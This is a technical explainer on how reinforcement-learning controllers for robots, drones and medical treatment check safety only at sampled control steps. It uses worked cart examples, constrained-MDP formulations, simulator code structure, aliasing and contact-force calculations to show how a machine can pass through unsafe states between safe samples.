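# What learned controllers miss between control steps: intersample behaviour and safety in reinforcement learning

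## What happens between two decisions of a learned controller?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error: a scoring rule rates the results of the program's actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to raise later scores. Engineers use it to make controllers for walking robots, robot arms and drones. Such a controller reads the sensors at fixed moments, picks an action and holds it until the next reading, while the machine keeps moving. Control engineers call what the machine does between readings its *intersample behaviour*. It matters for safety because a machine can be in an acceptable position at every reading and still pass through an unacceptable one in between.

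### The control loop

The controller first takes a *sample* by reading the machine's state, meaning the positions and speeds that describe its motion at that instant. A function called the *policy*, usually a neural network, turns the sample into an action. The controller holds that action constant for a time T, then takes the next sample. The interval between two consecutive decisions is a *control step*, and holding the action constant across it is a *zero-order hold* (a constant is a polynomial of degree zero). In the notation of *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy π computes the action uₖ = π(xₖ) from the k-th sample xₖ, and u(t) = uₖ from that sample until the next.

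The action can be a target instead of a force. Walking robots commonly receive a target angle for each joint, and a simple formula converts the distance from the target into a motor torque. The torque varies during the control step as the joint moves, while the target stays fixed. Drones can work similarly. In *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy outputs accelerations, the system converts them into position references that stay constant over the step, and a much faster low-level controller tracks those references. Such an inner loop makes the motion smoother, but it does not change the policy's decision, and a plain tracking formula has no term for regions the machine must avoid.

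Training mostly takes place in a simulator, which computes motion in short time increments called *physics substeps*. The number of substeps in one control step is the *decimation* (or frame skip). Once per control step, the training environment returns a *reward*, a number that measures progress on the task. If the designers want to discourage danger, it also returns a *step cost*, a penalty for being in an unsafe state. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) uses a standard way to combine the two, which is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward whose expected total costs stay below a limit. Both totals have one term per time step, however long the step lasts.

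The time between decisions, T, depends on the machine. A common rate for legged robots is 50 decisions a second, which makes T = 0.02 seconds. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses that rate for all four of its robots and holds the joint targets fixed while the simulator advances. Three of the robots get four physics substeps of 5 milliseconds per control step, and the fourth, a small gorilla with eight motors, gets ten of 2 milliseconds. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks for a humanoid robot, also runs control at 50 Hz but simulates the physics in steps of 1 millisecond, so each command is held for 20 substeps.

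The same rate turns up on real hardware. Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025), in *MuJoCo Playground*, ran their walking policies at 50 Hz on physical robots whose hardware interfaces communicate at 500 to 2000 Hz. The electronics therefore exchange data some 10 to 40 times for each decision of the policy. One of their four-legged robots recovered from a kick while travelling at about 2 metres per second, a speed at which the body covers 4 centimetres in a single control step. Their other tasks show how far the rate can vary:

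- a robot arm that pushes a block by direct torque control decides 200 times a second
- a robot hand that turns a cube decides 20 times a second
- an arm that picks up a block from camera images decides 15 times a second, or once every 67 milliseconds

Some policies output a whole sequence of actions at once and carry out several of them before using a new observation, so they use new observations less often than their command rate suggests. Among the methods that Zhang and colleagues compare, an imitation learning method replans after eight actions and a reinforcement learning method trained on a fixed dataset replans after sixteen. At 50 Hz, these intervals last 0.16 and 0.32 seconds. The command still changes every 0.02 seconds, but it follows a plan that the policy fixed at the start of the sequence.

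### The cart and its one-step map

A cart on a straight, frictionless track is enough to show what the loop leaves out. The cart has position x and velocity v, and the policy chooses its acceleration u. Since u is constant during the control step, the velocity after a time t is v + ut, and the position is

x(t) = x + vt + ut²/2, for t between 0 and T.

Putting t = T gives the next sample:

next position = x + vT + uT²/2

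next velocity = v + uT

This pair of equations is the *one-step map*, which gives the next sample from the present sample and the chosen action. The map is exact for any T if the cart's acceleration is constant.

With T = 0.2 seconds, the cart is at 0.99 metres and moving right at 0.4 metres per second when the policy brakes with u = −4 metres per second squared. The map gives a next position of 0.99 + 0.08 − 0.08 = 0.99 metres and a next velocity of −0.4 metres per second. A second cart that stands still at 0.99 metres with u = 0 has the same next position, so the position readings don't show that the first cart moved right and came back during the step.

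The one-step map keeps only the value of x(t) at t = T, and for some systems that is not enough to recover the rest of the path. The cart's velocity readings differ, and anyone who has x, v, u and the formula for x(t) can draw its whole path, but that formula is the continuous-time model. Suppose the cart carries a thin, springy mast, too light to disturb it, which swings without friction exactly once every T seconds. At every sample, the mast is then at the same angle and moving at the same speed, so its one-step map is "next state equals present state". A stiffer mast that swings exactly twice every T seconds has the same map, although it follows a different path between samples.

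Control engineers knew about this long before robots used learned controllers. *Hidden oscillations in sampled-data control systems* (Jury, 1957) analysed oscillations that occur between sampling instants. The standard tool of the time, the z-transform, represents a signal by its values at the samples. Jury showed that it fails to reveal such an oscillation when the sampling period is at least half the oscillation's period. For the swinging mast, the sampling period is well above that threshold.

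In *A Retrospective View on Sampled-Data Control Systems*, Yamamoto recalls being puzzled as a student when his lecturer replaced the real system with one that had an extra, fictitious sampler at its output. This makes the mathematics far easier, but the model no longer includes the intersample behaviour. Yamamoto later designed two controllers for the same unstable system, one from the sampled model alone and one that took the whole interval between samples into account. With both controllers, the response to a disturbance died away quickly at the samples. The controller designed from the sampled model looked better in that model, but it left large ripples between the samples.

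### Sampled safety and continuous-time safety

Ripples may only be a nuisance. Deciding when intersample behaviour is dangerous requires a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable states. This boundary is usually defined by a *safety function* h, which assigns a number to every state and is at least zero exactly when the state is safe. For example, if people are working beyond the 1-metre mark of the cart's track, we can use h(x) = 1 − x.

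Two different promises can now go by the name of safety:

- *Sampled safety*: h ≥ 0 at every sample, that is, at the times 0, T, 2T and so on.
- *Continuous-time safety*: h ≥ 0 at every instant, between samples included.

Safety at all times implies safety at the samples, but the braking cart shows that the reverse is not true. At both samples the cart has h = 0.01, which puts it a centimetre on the safe side of the line. Halfway through the control step, at t = 0.1, its position is 0.99 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 1.01 metres, so h = −0.01 and the cart is a centimetre over the line. How far such an excursion can go depends on the speed, the acceleration and T.

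Whether safety at the samples guarantees safety between them also depends on what h measures. Suppose the rule for the cart were a speed limit. The cart's velocity changes linearly during the step, so its highest speed occurs at the start or the end, and a cart that is within the limit at both samples is within it throughout. Position follows a curve, so it can pass a limit between two samples that are both within it.

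In control theory, "safe" normally has the stronger meaning. Bahati, Ong and Ames, in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, call a system safe when every trajectory that starts in the set where h ≥ 0 always stays there. They point out that controllers designed in discrete time guarantee this only at the sampling instants, so the system may leave the set while the controller holds its input.

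Work on learned policies often guarantees safety only at the control steps. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* gives theoretical guarantees for the sampled system, and extending them to continuous time requires sufficiently regular dynamics and a fast enough control rate. The drone work likewise certifies the policy at its decision steps and uses a separate theorem to show that the physical flight is safe. Constrained reinforcement learning can offer an even weaker guarantee. In its general form, it limits the expected total cost, an average over many runs, so a policy can satisfy the constraint while particular runs pass through unsafe states even at the control steps.

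The distinction also applies outside robotics. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) concerns treatment policies that can act only at clinical interactions, while the patient's condition keeps changing between them. A patient who is within safe limits at every interaction may have been outside them in between, which the paper calls "hidden safety violations".

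### Three errors that are not the gap

Simulated and real robots disagree for many reasons, and it is easy to file intersample behaviour under one of the better-known ones.

Numerical integration error is the most likely candidate, since it also concerns what happens inside a control step. The motion of a robot with feet on the ground has no simple formula like the cart's, so the simulator approximates it substep by substep. The simplest such scheme, Euler's method, holds the velocity fixed during each substep. With n substeps, the resulting error in the cart's position at the next sample is |u|T²/(2n). In the braking example, that is 2 centimetres with four substeps and 4 millimetres with twenty.

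Errors of this kind can spoil training. *GS-Playground* (2026) reports that the widely used simulator Isaac Lab ran faster with one physics substep per control step, but a four-legged robot trained in it to walk did not reach a competitive reward. More substeps fix this by making the computed motion accurate, but they do not change the motion itself. The braking cart still crosses the line by a centimetre and comes back, however finely the simulator computes its path.

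Sensor noise makes the measurement at each sampled instant less accurate. Zakka and colleagues add noise to the sensor readings during training so that their policies learn to cope with it; for the cube in the robot hand, they add errors of 2 centimetres in position and 0.1 radians in rotation. Li and colleagues add no observation noise by default, but their policies still receive readings only 50 times a second. Better sensors would make the readings more accurate but would not tell the controller what happens between them.

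Actuation delay is the time between choosing an action and its taking effect. On the cart, the previous acceleration continues into the new control step during the delay, so the path has two arcs instead of the one used in the one-step map, and the cart is somewhere else at the next sample. Real machines have such delays, and Zakka and colleagues train with random ones, including a lag of up to 250 milliseconds in closing a gripper. A designer who knows the delay can correct the one-step map and calculate the endpoints exactly again.

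None of the three applies to the braking cart. Its position comes from an exact formula, both samples are perfect, and braking begins at the instant of the first sample. The cart is at 0.99 metres at both the start and end of the control step, but it reaches 1.01 metres in between.

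## Why does reinforcement learning record only the step boundaries?

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning suits problems in which nothing happens between decisions. In the game of Go, for example, the board doesn't change until a player moves. Zhu, Zhang and Zhang (2025) point out in *Optimal-PhiBE* that the field's best-known successes, including AlphaGo, mostly come from settings like this, whereas a robot or a patient keeps changing whether or not anyone acts. Researchers use the same mathematics for both kinds of problem, and the software that trains robots has the same structure.

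### The Markov decision process

The mathematical model is called a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build it from these parts:

- the possible states s and actions a
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ after action a in state s
- a reward function r(s, a)
- a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less
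- a probability distribution over starting states, and the number of steps in an episode (one run of the task)

For the cart, the state s is the pair (x, v), the action a is the acceleration u, and the transition rule is the one-step map. If the motion is partly random, P assigns probabilities to several next states. Either way, the rule relates only the states at successive samples. An MDP counts time only in steps, so it has no symbol for the state partway through a step.

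"Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state, and that knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction. This property concerns only the future, and different pasts can lead to the same state. The braking cart from the previous section starts its control step at 0.99 metres, crosses the 1-metre line and ends at 0.99 metres with a velocity of −0.4 metres per second. A second cart starts at 0.87 metres, moving right at 1.6 metres per second, and brakes with u = −10. After 0.2 seconds it is also at 0.99 metres with a velocity of −0.4 metres per second, but it turned round at 0.998 metres and never crossed the line. The two carts have the same future under any policy, and a penalty that depends only on the new state must be the same for both.

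The definition of an MDP would allow a better penalty. Rewards and costs may depend on s and a together, and for the cart these determine the whole path, so a designer could charge for the farthest point the cart reaches during the step. The usual way of turning a continuous problem into an MDP does something simpler. Zhu and colleagues start from a reward rate r that accumulates at every instant, so that the total is the integral of e^(−βt) r(s(t), a(t)) over time, where β sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. The MDP replaces this integral with the sum

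r(s₀, a₀)T + γ r(s₁, a₁)T + γ² r(s₂, a₂)T + …, with γ = e^(−βT).

Each term takes the reward rate at one sample and treats it as the rate for the whole control step.

Suppose the designer penalises the cart at a rate of 1 per second while it is beyond the line. The braking cart is beyond it from t = 0.029 to t = 0.171, which is about 0.14 seconds, or 71% of the control step, so the correct penalty is 0.14. The sum gives zero, because the cart is at 0.99 metres when the step begins. Using the rate at the end of the step also gives zero. Zhu and colleagues note that the error of this approximation is especially large for reward functions that oscillate strongly, and that designers often make rewards vary sharply to separate good outcomes from bad ones. A penalty that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a forbidden region is an extreme case of sharp variation.

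### Constraints that range over steps

Safe reinforcement learning usually uses a *constrained* MDP, which adds a safety requirement to the parts above. One such requirement is a limit d on the expected total of the step costs c(s, a), as in the previous section. Wachi and colleagues collect seven common versions. In the table, k is the step number, E is an average over runs and P is a probability.

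| Type of constraint | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[sum over k of γᵏ c(sₖ, aₖ)] ≤ d |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[sum over k of γᵏ × (1 if sₖ is unsafe, otherwise 0)] ≤ d |
| Joint chance constraint | P(sₖ is unsafe for at least one k) ≤ d |
| Expected cost at every step | E[c(sₖ, aₖ)] ≤ dₖ for every k |
| Total cost with certainty | P(sum over k of γᵏ c(sₖ, aₖ) ≤ d) = 1 |
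| Cost at every step with certainty | P(c(sₖ, aₖ) ≤ d) = 1 for every k |
| The same with a changing limit | P(c(sₖ, aₖ) ≤ dₖ) = 1 for every k |

These requirements differ greatly in strength. The first limits only an average over runs, whereas the last two permit no violation at any step. Wachi and colleagues connect the last two with applications such as planetary exploration and medical treatment. But k is a whole number in every row, so "at every step" means only at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is sampled safety.

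A cart that swings back and forth can satisfy all seven requirements in the table while repeatedly crossing the line. Suppose its policy chooses u = −4 whenever the velocity is 0.4 and u = +4 whenever it is −0.4. If the cart starts at 0.99 metres and moves right, it is back at 0.99 metres at every sample. Between samples, it alternates between going out to 1.01 metres and going back to 0.97 metres. If c is 1 for a sample beyond the line and 0 otherwise, every step cost is zero, so the policy meets every requirement even with all limits set to zero. After 100 steps, or 20 seconds, the cart has gone over the line 50 times and spent about 7 seconds beyond it.

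Stricter formulations have not changed this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (2023), argue that a limit on the total cost of a run suits something like energy consumption, while avoiding accidents requires a constraint "at every decision-making step". They add that checking one step at a time can be too late, because a car one step from an obstacle may have no action that avoids a crash. They therefore limit the expected discounted sum of all future step costs from every state that the policy visits. With the limit they use, this covers at least the next 100 steps. This gives the car a reason to brake early, but the sum is still zero for the swinging cart because its recorded cost is zero at every step.

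Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, drop the cost budget. They convert the violation c at each step into a probability of continuing, exp(−λc), where λ sets how sharply a violation lowers that probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the run "survives" to a given step, and later rewards count only in proportion to it. Their main application is a simulated human body with 90 muscles, for which exceeding a limit on joint torque or ground force is a sign that the gait is getting worse, so it makes little sense to let steps within the limits offset later violations. However, the input is still one violation signal per step, and a step with c = 0 has a continuation probability of 1, so the swinging cart would keep a survival probability of 1 throughout the run.

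### Different motions with the same samples

If the reward and cost omit the path between steps, a learner may be unable to reconstruct it, even with unlimited data. It would have to infer the system's laws of motion from samples and then compute what happens between them. But Zhu and colleagues write that, in general, infinitely many continuous-time systems produce the same discrete-time transitions, so the learner cannot tell from the data which system is the true one. Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*.

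Their example has a state with two coordinates, s₁ and s₂. In the true system, both shrink steadily towards zero unless the action pushes them:

ds₁/dt = −s₁ + a₁

ds₂/dt = −s₂ + a₂

In the alternative system, the state shrinks at the same rate but also circles the origin once per control step. With the action at zero, its equations are

ds₁/dt = −s₁ + (2π/T)s₂

ds₂/dt = −(2π/T)s₁ − s₂

After exactly T seconds the rotation completes a full turn, so it has no effect on the sample. Zhu and colleagues adjust how the action enters the alternative system so that the samples also agree for all other held actions.

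If T = 0.2 seconds and both systems start at (1, 0) with the action held at zero, both are at (0.82, 0) at the next sample. Halfway there, the true system is at (0.90, 0) and the alternative is at (−0.90, 0). If the safe states are those with s₁ ≥ 0, so that h = s₁, the true system stays safe, while the alternative is in the unsafe region for half of every control step. Their states at the samples are identical. Systems that circle two, three or any larger whole number of times per control step would match them too, so there are infinitely many candidates. The springy masts in the previous section are a mechanical example.

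The example's assumptions favour the learner, which knows in advance that the system is linear and knows the transition rule exactly, as if it had infinitely many recorded runs, so more data of the same kind would not help. Zhu and colleagues also computed the best policy for the alternative system and applied it to the true one, where it did much worse than the best policy for the true system.

A log contains only the state, action and reward at times 0, T, 2T and so on, so a learner that has nothing else cannot distinguish a system that is safe between samples from one that is not. An engineer can often supply the missing information. For example, the mechanics of a rigid cart on a track rule out a system that circles five times a second. Such candidates are harder to rule out for machines with flexible parts, and for patients, whose physiology nobody can describe as precisely as a cart's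 motion. Sampling at a second, different interval would also eliminate some candidates. Readings every 0.15 seconds would expose a system that circles once every 0.2 seconds, because it completes only three quarters of a turn between readings, but they would miss one that circles four times in 0.2 seconds, because it completes exactly three turns.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms never estimate the continuous-time system, so they avoid choosing a wrong model of it. They learn directly from transitions, and two systems with identical transitions and step costs give them identical training data. They therefore arrive at the same policy for the safe system and the unsafe one. The method that Zhu and colleagues propose puts the transitions into a continuous-time equation, but it also uses only the samples. They show that its error stays small when the system changes slowly in the absence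 of control, which is an assumption about the motion between samples. This assumption is reasonable for many machines, but samples at a single fixed interval cannot confirm it.

### The order of operations in training code

In a simulator, the motion between samples is available, at least briefly, because the program has to compute it. Training environments nevertheless have much the same structure as an MDP. A training algorithm calls a function, normally named *step*, once per control step. In outline, it does this:

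```
step(action):
    repeat for each physics substep:
        apply the action
        advance the physics by one substep
    from the state at the end, compute the
        observation, reward, cost and termination
    return all four
```

A termination signal ends the episode early, for example because the robot has fallen. With four substeps and exact arithmetic, the braking cart's position after each substep is 1.005, 1.010, 1.005 and 0.990 metres. The first three positions are unsafe, but the program overwrites each one with the next, so the cost function receives only 0.990 when the loop ends.

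The simulator Isaac Lab follows this outline closely. Its source code has a loop that repeats once per physics substep. After the loop, the program checks for termination, calculates the reward, resets any robots whose episodes have ended, and then assembles the observations. The documentation describes two ways to build an environment, one from ready-made components and one from the designer's own functions, and both handle reward and termination after the physics. Neither returns a separate cost, so a designer who wants to penalise danger has to include the penalty in the reward or end the episode.

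Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.manager_based_env* shows that the program reapplies the action and refreshes the stored scene data at each substep of the loop. This lets a sensor, for instance, keep a short history of contact forces for a reward function to use later. But by default, the functions that evaluate the state run only after the last substep.

Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning, includes robot tasks based on the physics simulator MuJoCo. The number of substeps, called *frame_skip* in the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, is usually small. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* lists 2 for balancing a pendulum and 5 for an arm that pushes an object. *Mujoco* (2020) reproduces task code from OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium. The code for one walking task records the robot's horizontal position before and after a single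 call that runs all the substeps. A separate health check tests whether the body's current height and angle are within set ranges. If the body dips below the minimum height during the call and comes back up before the end, the check does not detect the dip.

That code does calculate one quantity over the whole interval, the robot's average velocity, by dividing the change in position by the time between the two samples. This average can miss motion as completely as a single reading can. For the braking cart, it would be (0.99 − 0.99)/0.2 = 0, although the cart is moving at 0.4 metres per second at both samples.

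Safety-Gymnasium is the most relevant of the three because it was built for research on safe learning. Its package description shows that the *step* function returns a cost along with the reward. By default, each environment step consists of ten physics steps. One function call runs all ten and, according to the interface documentation, returns no value, which suggests that the cost is computed from the state after the last physics step. In any case, the learner gets a single cost for all ten. OmniSafe, a library of safe learning algorithms that trains on these tasks, receives one observation, one reward, one cost and one pair of end-of-episode signals for each action, and passes them on unchanged apart from their data format.

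The standard code of Isaac Lab and the older Gym code evaluate the state only after the loop, and Safety-Gymnasium's interface fits the same pattern. This arrangement is common elsewhere. OmniDrones, a drone simulator, runs its substeps and then computes the state and observation. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco* is a partial exception, because it calls two functions that a designer can fill in, one before and one after every physics step. A designer could use the second to check h ten times per control step. However, the reward function receives only the previous observation, the action and the new observation, so the designer would have to store the result of the check and add it to the reward.

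### Where the intermediate states go

The discarded states are complete enough to evaluate. At each physics step, MuJoCo calculates accelerations from the current state and then advances the state by one time step, so positions and velocities exist at every substep. The household benchmark in the previous section has 20 substeps per control step, so the simulator computes 20 new states, but the training algorithm receives only one of them.

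Storing runs in a dataset makes the loss more permanent. Minari is a format for sharing recorded runs so that others can train policies without access to the original environment. Each record in Minari's *StepData* covers one environment step and contains the action, the next observation, signals for the end of the episode and an open field for extra information. Later users can find the intermediate states in the dataset only if the environment's designer put them in that field.

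A user who still has the simulator can sometimes recover the states between step boundaries. Isaac Lab, for example, has a function that sets an environment to a given state, so the user can run the same action again and check every substep with separate code. This requires the full simulation state, which may contain more than the policy's observation, and physics that gives the same result when the action is repeated.

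Motion on hardware can't be recorded after the fact. The walking robots described earlier exchange data with their motors between decisions, so engineers who save those readings have a record of the joints between samples. But that record leaves out some things that matter for safety. If a camera is the only way to tell how close an arm came to a person, the closest approach may fall between two frames and be missing from every log. In medicine, the interval between measurements can be much longer. Zhu and colleagues note that blood pressure data contain only the values from the moments when someone took a measurement.

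## What can go wrong between two safe samples?

Between two safe samples, a machine can pass through a narrow hazard, cross a boundary and come back, or oscillate in time with the sampling. It can also hit something so briefly that the contact starts and ends between samples. We can use simple mechanics to calculate how likely the samples are to miss such events, and how far into the unsafe region the machine can go.

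### Passing through a narrow hazard

A machine moving at speed v covers a distance vT in one control step, so its samples lie vT apart along its path. A hazard of width w fits between two samples if w is less than vT. If the timing is random, so that the samples are equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the hazard, the probability that at least one lands inside it is

min(1, w/(vT)).

A system that moves at 10 metres per second and makes 50 decisions a second has samples 0.2 metres apart. A hazard 0.1 metres wide spans half that distance, so the samples miss it on half of all crossings. The four-legged robot that travelled at 2 metres per second has samples 4 centimetres apart. If we treat the robot as a point, its samples would miss a cable 1 centimetre thick on three crossings in four.

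With random timing, the recorded penalty can still be right on average. Each crossing of the 0.1-metre hazard lasts 0.01 seconds. Suppose the penalty is 1 per second in the hazard, and each unsafe sample counts as a full control step of 0.02 seconds. Half of the crossings then receive a penalty of 0.02 and the others receive none, which averages to the correct 0.01. This works only if the harm is proportional to the time spent in the hazard. If a drone's rotor hits a rope, a single crossing causes the damage, however brief it is. At 20 metres per second, the samples would detect only a quarter of the crossings, so the average penalty would fall even though each crossing was at least as harmful.

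If the timing repeats exactly, the probability of registering a given hazard is either 0 or 1. For example, if every run starts at position zero and the samples fall at 0, 0.2, 0.4 metres and so on, every run misses a hazard between 1.05 and 1.15 metres. If the hazard were 10 centimetres closer to the start, it would contain the sample at 1 metre and every run would register it. More training runs change neither result. With random timing, the chance of missing the hazard ten times in a row is about one in a thousand, provided that training does not favour timings that miss.

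### Crossing a boundary and coming back

The braking cart has already shown that a machine can overshoot a line and return within one control step. Rounder numbers make the size of the overshoot easier to see. Let T = 1 second, and let the cart start at x = 0 with v = 1 and u = −2. Its path is

x(t) = t − t²,

which is zero at both samples and 0.25 metres halfway between them. If everything to the right of zero is unsafe, then h(x) = −x. Both samples have h = 0, which is just safe, but the cart is over the line for the whole interval between them.

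A cart returns to its starting point after one control step whenever u = −2v/T. It turns round at T/2, after travelling vT/4, or |u|T²/8. Starting slightly further back helps only a little. If this distance is 25 centimetres and the cart starts 5 centimetres before the line, both samples are 5 centimetres inside the safe region, but the cart still goes 20 centimetres past the line and spends 89% of the step there.

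The cart therefore has sampled safety but not continuous-time safety. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) requires safety only at the sample times, although it notes that research on sampled control usually requires safety between samples too.

Some violations caused by sampling are visible at the samples. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) demonstrates on a toy problem that a control rule that is safe in continuous time can break the safety constraints when it acts only at discrete steps. For example, at 1 metre per second and with brakes of 2 metres per second squared, the cart needs 25 centimetres to stop. A controller that reacts at every instant can wait until the cart is exactly 25 centimetres from the line. With T = 0.2 seconds, the cart may be 26 centimetres away at one sample, where the rule does not yet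 call for braking. At the next sample it is 6 centimetres away, and it stops 19 centimetres past the line. Two samples fall beyond the line during the braking, so a training environment would penalise this mistake, although it would not penalise the path t − t².

### Oscillations that look still or slow

An oscillation can repeat the same hidden movement in every control step. Sampling can also make a fast oscillation look like a slow one, an effect called *aliasing*. *Computer Control*, by Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén, gives an example with one sample per second. A sine wave of 0.9 cycles per second and another of 0.1 cycles per second, suitably shifted in time, have the same value at every sample, so no calculation on the samples can determine which wave produced them.

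Two sine waves can match at every sample when their frequencies add up to, or differ by, a whole multiple of the sampling rate. For a walking robot whose policy makes 50 decisions a second, a vibration of 50 cycles per second looks like no motion. A vibration of 49 cycles per second looks like a slow sway that repeats once a second, and the policy may act to correct this sway even though the robot isn't swaying.

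A similar problem occurs in video games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a neural network to play Atari games from the screen image. To save computation, the program saw and chose an action on only every k-th frame, and repeated its last action on the frames it skipped. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) reports that enemy shots in Space Invaders appear only every second frame. If they appear on odd-numbered frames, a program that sees frames 4, 8, 12 and so on never sees a shot, while one that sees frames 3, 6, 9, 12 and so on sees shots in half of the frames it sees.

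Huang (2016), in *Invisible lasers in Space Invaders under frame_skip=4*, recalls that the 2013 work used a frame skip of 3 for this game because the shots vanished at 4. Huang later found that the learning program's input did show the shots at a skip of 4, although a person watching the game window still couldn't see them. According to the replies, the game software averages the last two frames, while DeepMind's method takes the brighter value of each pixel from the two. Both methods preserve the shot because at least one of the two frames shows it. Huang adds that OpenAI Gym chose the frame skip at random from 2, 3 and 4, which stops the program from receiving only even-numbered frames for long.

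When frames are skipped in these games, the learner does not see them but may still receive their rewards. In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), the training setup adds up the rewards from all skipped frames, so the learner still receives the points for a hit in a frame it did not see. The usual robot environments evaluate the state only after the last physics substep, so the learner gets neither an observation nor a reward for an event in an earlier substep.

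### Hidden oscillations and pathological sampling

Jury traced hidden oscillations to systems that oscillate in response to a brief push. The standard z-transform can miss these oscillations, so Jury recommended the *modified* z-transform, which also gives the output at chosen points between samples. It does this as if the sampler ran a fraction of a step out of sync with the controller. For the path t − t², a sampler shifted by half a step would read 0.25 instead of 0.

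In a 1966 journal letter, Marciniak summed up the condition in terms of *poles*, numbers that describe a system's natural motions. A pole can be complex, with a real part that sets how fast the motion grows or decays and an imaginary part ω that sets how fast it oscillates. Hidden oscillations can occur if the system has complex poles. To avoid them, T must be shorter than Jury's threshold of half an oscillation period, which is π/ω seconds.

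Sampling can affect control as well as measurement. Suppose a spring ties the cart to a wall so that it oscillates exactly once per second, and T = 1. If the cart starts at rest at x = 0 and the policy holds an acceleration u, its path is

x(t) = (u/ω²)(1 − cos ωt), with ω = 2π.

After one second the cart is back at zero and at rest, whatever u was. After half a second, it is at 2u/ω², which is 10 centimetres for u = 2 and 20 centimetres for u = 4. The policy's action therefore determines how far the cart moves between samples but has no effect on the samples themselves.

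A system is *controllable* if some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other. The cart on the spring is controllable if the policy can change u at any time, but not if it must hold u for exactly one second. Yang, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Controllability of Networked Sampled-data Systems*, describe sampling that destroys controllability as *pathological*. The test uses the system's eigenvalues, which are numbers of the same kind as the poles. Sampling is non-pathological if no two eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂ satisfy

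λ₁ − λ₂ = 2πki/T, where k is any whole number except zero and i is the square root of −1.

If two eigenvalues differ by such an amount, their motions grow or shrink by the same factor in each control step and turn through the same angle, apart from whole turns, so a held action cannot steer them separately. The cart on the spring has eigenvalues iω and −iω, which differ by 2iω, so the test fails whenever T is a whole number of half-periods. When T is half a period, the cart's velocity changes sign from one sample to the next but keeps the same size, whatever the policy does.

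Control theorists associate this result with Kalman, Ho and Narendra, who studied the controllability of linear systems in the early 1960s. A companion result concerns *observability*, which means that the measurements are enough to work out the full state. Babaali and Egerstedt use the name Kalman–Bertram criterion for the condition that keeps a system observable after sampling. Sampling can destroy observability. For example, if a cart oscillates around zero and the controller measures only its position, every half-period as it passes through zero, then every reading is zero however large the swing.

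T would match the spring's period exactly only by coincidence, but a near match causes almost the same trouble. If the control step lasts 1.01 seconds instead of 1, holding u changes the velocity at the next sample by only about 0.01u, compared with about 1.01u without the spring. The policy would need an action roughly a hundred times as large to change the velocity as much, and the excursion between samples would be a hundred times as large too.

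The cart without a spring has two eigenvalues equal to zero, so no sampling period T is pathological for it. Wittenmark and colleagues model the arm of a disk drive with equations of the same form, but note that this neglects the arm's resonances. An engineer who checked only the simplified equations would find no pathological sampling period, even if the real, slightly flexible arm had one.

In machines with several connected parts, the connections also affect whether the system stays controllable when sampled. Yang and colleagues give an example of two identical linked systems whose eigenvalues are 1 + i and 1 − i. The network is controllable in continuous time but not when sampled with a period of π. They also show that suitable connections can keep some networks controllable even if each part loses controllability when sampled alone. Another remedy they mention, from earlier work, is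 to add one step of a different length to the regular sampling pattern.

### Short contacts and force peaks

A contact can begin and end between two samples. If it lasts τ seconds and its timing is random, a sample falls within it with probability min(1, τ/T), the same formula as for a narrow hazard.

Suppose a foot with a mass m of 1 kilogram lands at a speed v of 1 metre per second on a surface that acts like a spring with stiffness k = 100,000 newtons per metre. If we ignore gravity and energy loss, the force rises and falls like half a sine wave. The contact lasts π√(m/k), or about 10 milliseconds, and the force peaks at v√(km), or about 316 newtons. With 50 decisions a second, a sample falls within the contact on about half the landings. If the limit is 250 newtons, the force exceeds it for 4.2 milliseconds, so a sample falls within the violation on about one landing in five.

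A surface 100 times as stiff raises the peak force to about 3,160 newtons, which makes the impact more damaging. It also shortens the contact to 1 millisecond, which makes the impact easier to miss, because a sample now falls within the contact on only one landing in twenty.

On both surfaces, the foot arrives at 1 metre per second and leaves at the same speed in the opposite direction, so the two landings can't be told apart by the velocities before and after contact. If the whole contact falls within one control step, the average force over that step is 100 newtons in either case. A learner given only the change in velocity would have no basis for preferring the softer landing. Checking every physics substep would help with the softer surface, but 5-millisecond substeps are too long to follow the 1-millisecond contact on the harder one.

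### How deep an excursion can be

If both endpoints of an interval are safe, a limit on how fast h can change also limits how far it can fall in between. Suppose h changes at a rate of at most L. Since h is at least zero at the first sample, it is at least −Lt after t seconds. Since it is also at least zero at the next sample, T − t seconds later, it must be at least −L(T − t). These two limits are equal halfway through the interval, where they give the lowest possible value:

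h ≥ −LT/2.

Bahati and colleagues assume that the whole state, including velocities, changes at a bounded rate, and note that this holds when the machine operates within a closed and bounded region. Multiplying that bound by the steepest slope of h gives L. This limit must also hold slightly outside the safe set, where excursions happen, so Bahati and colleagues extend their bound to a larger set.

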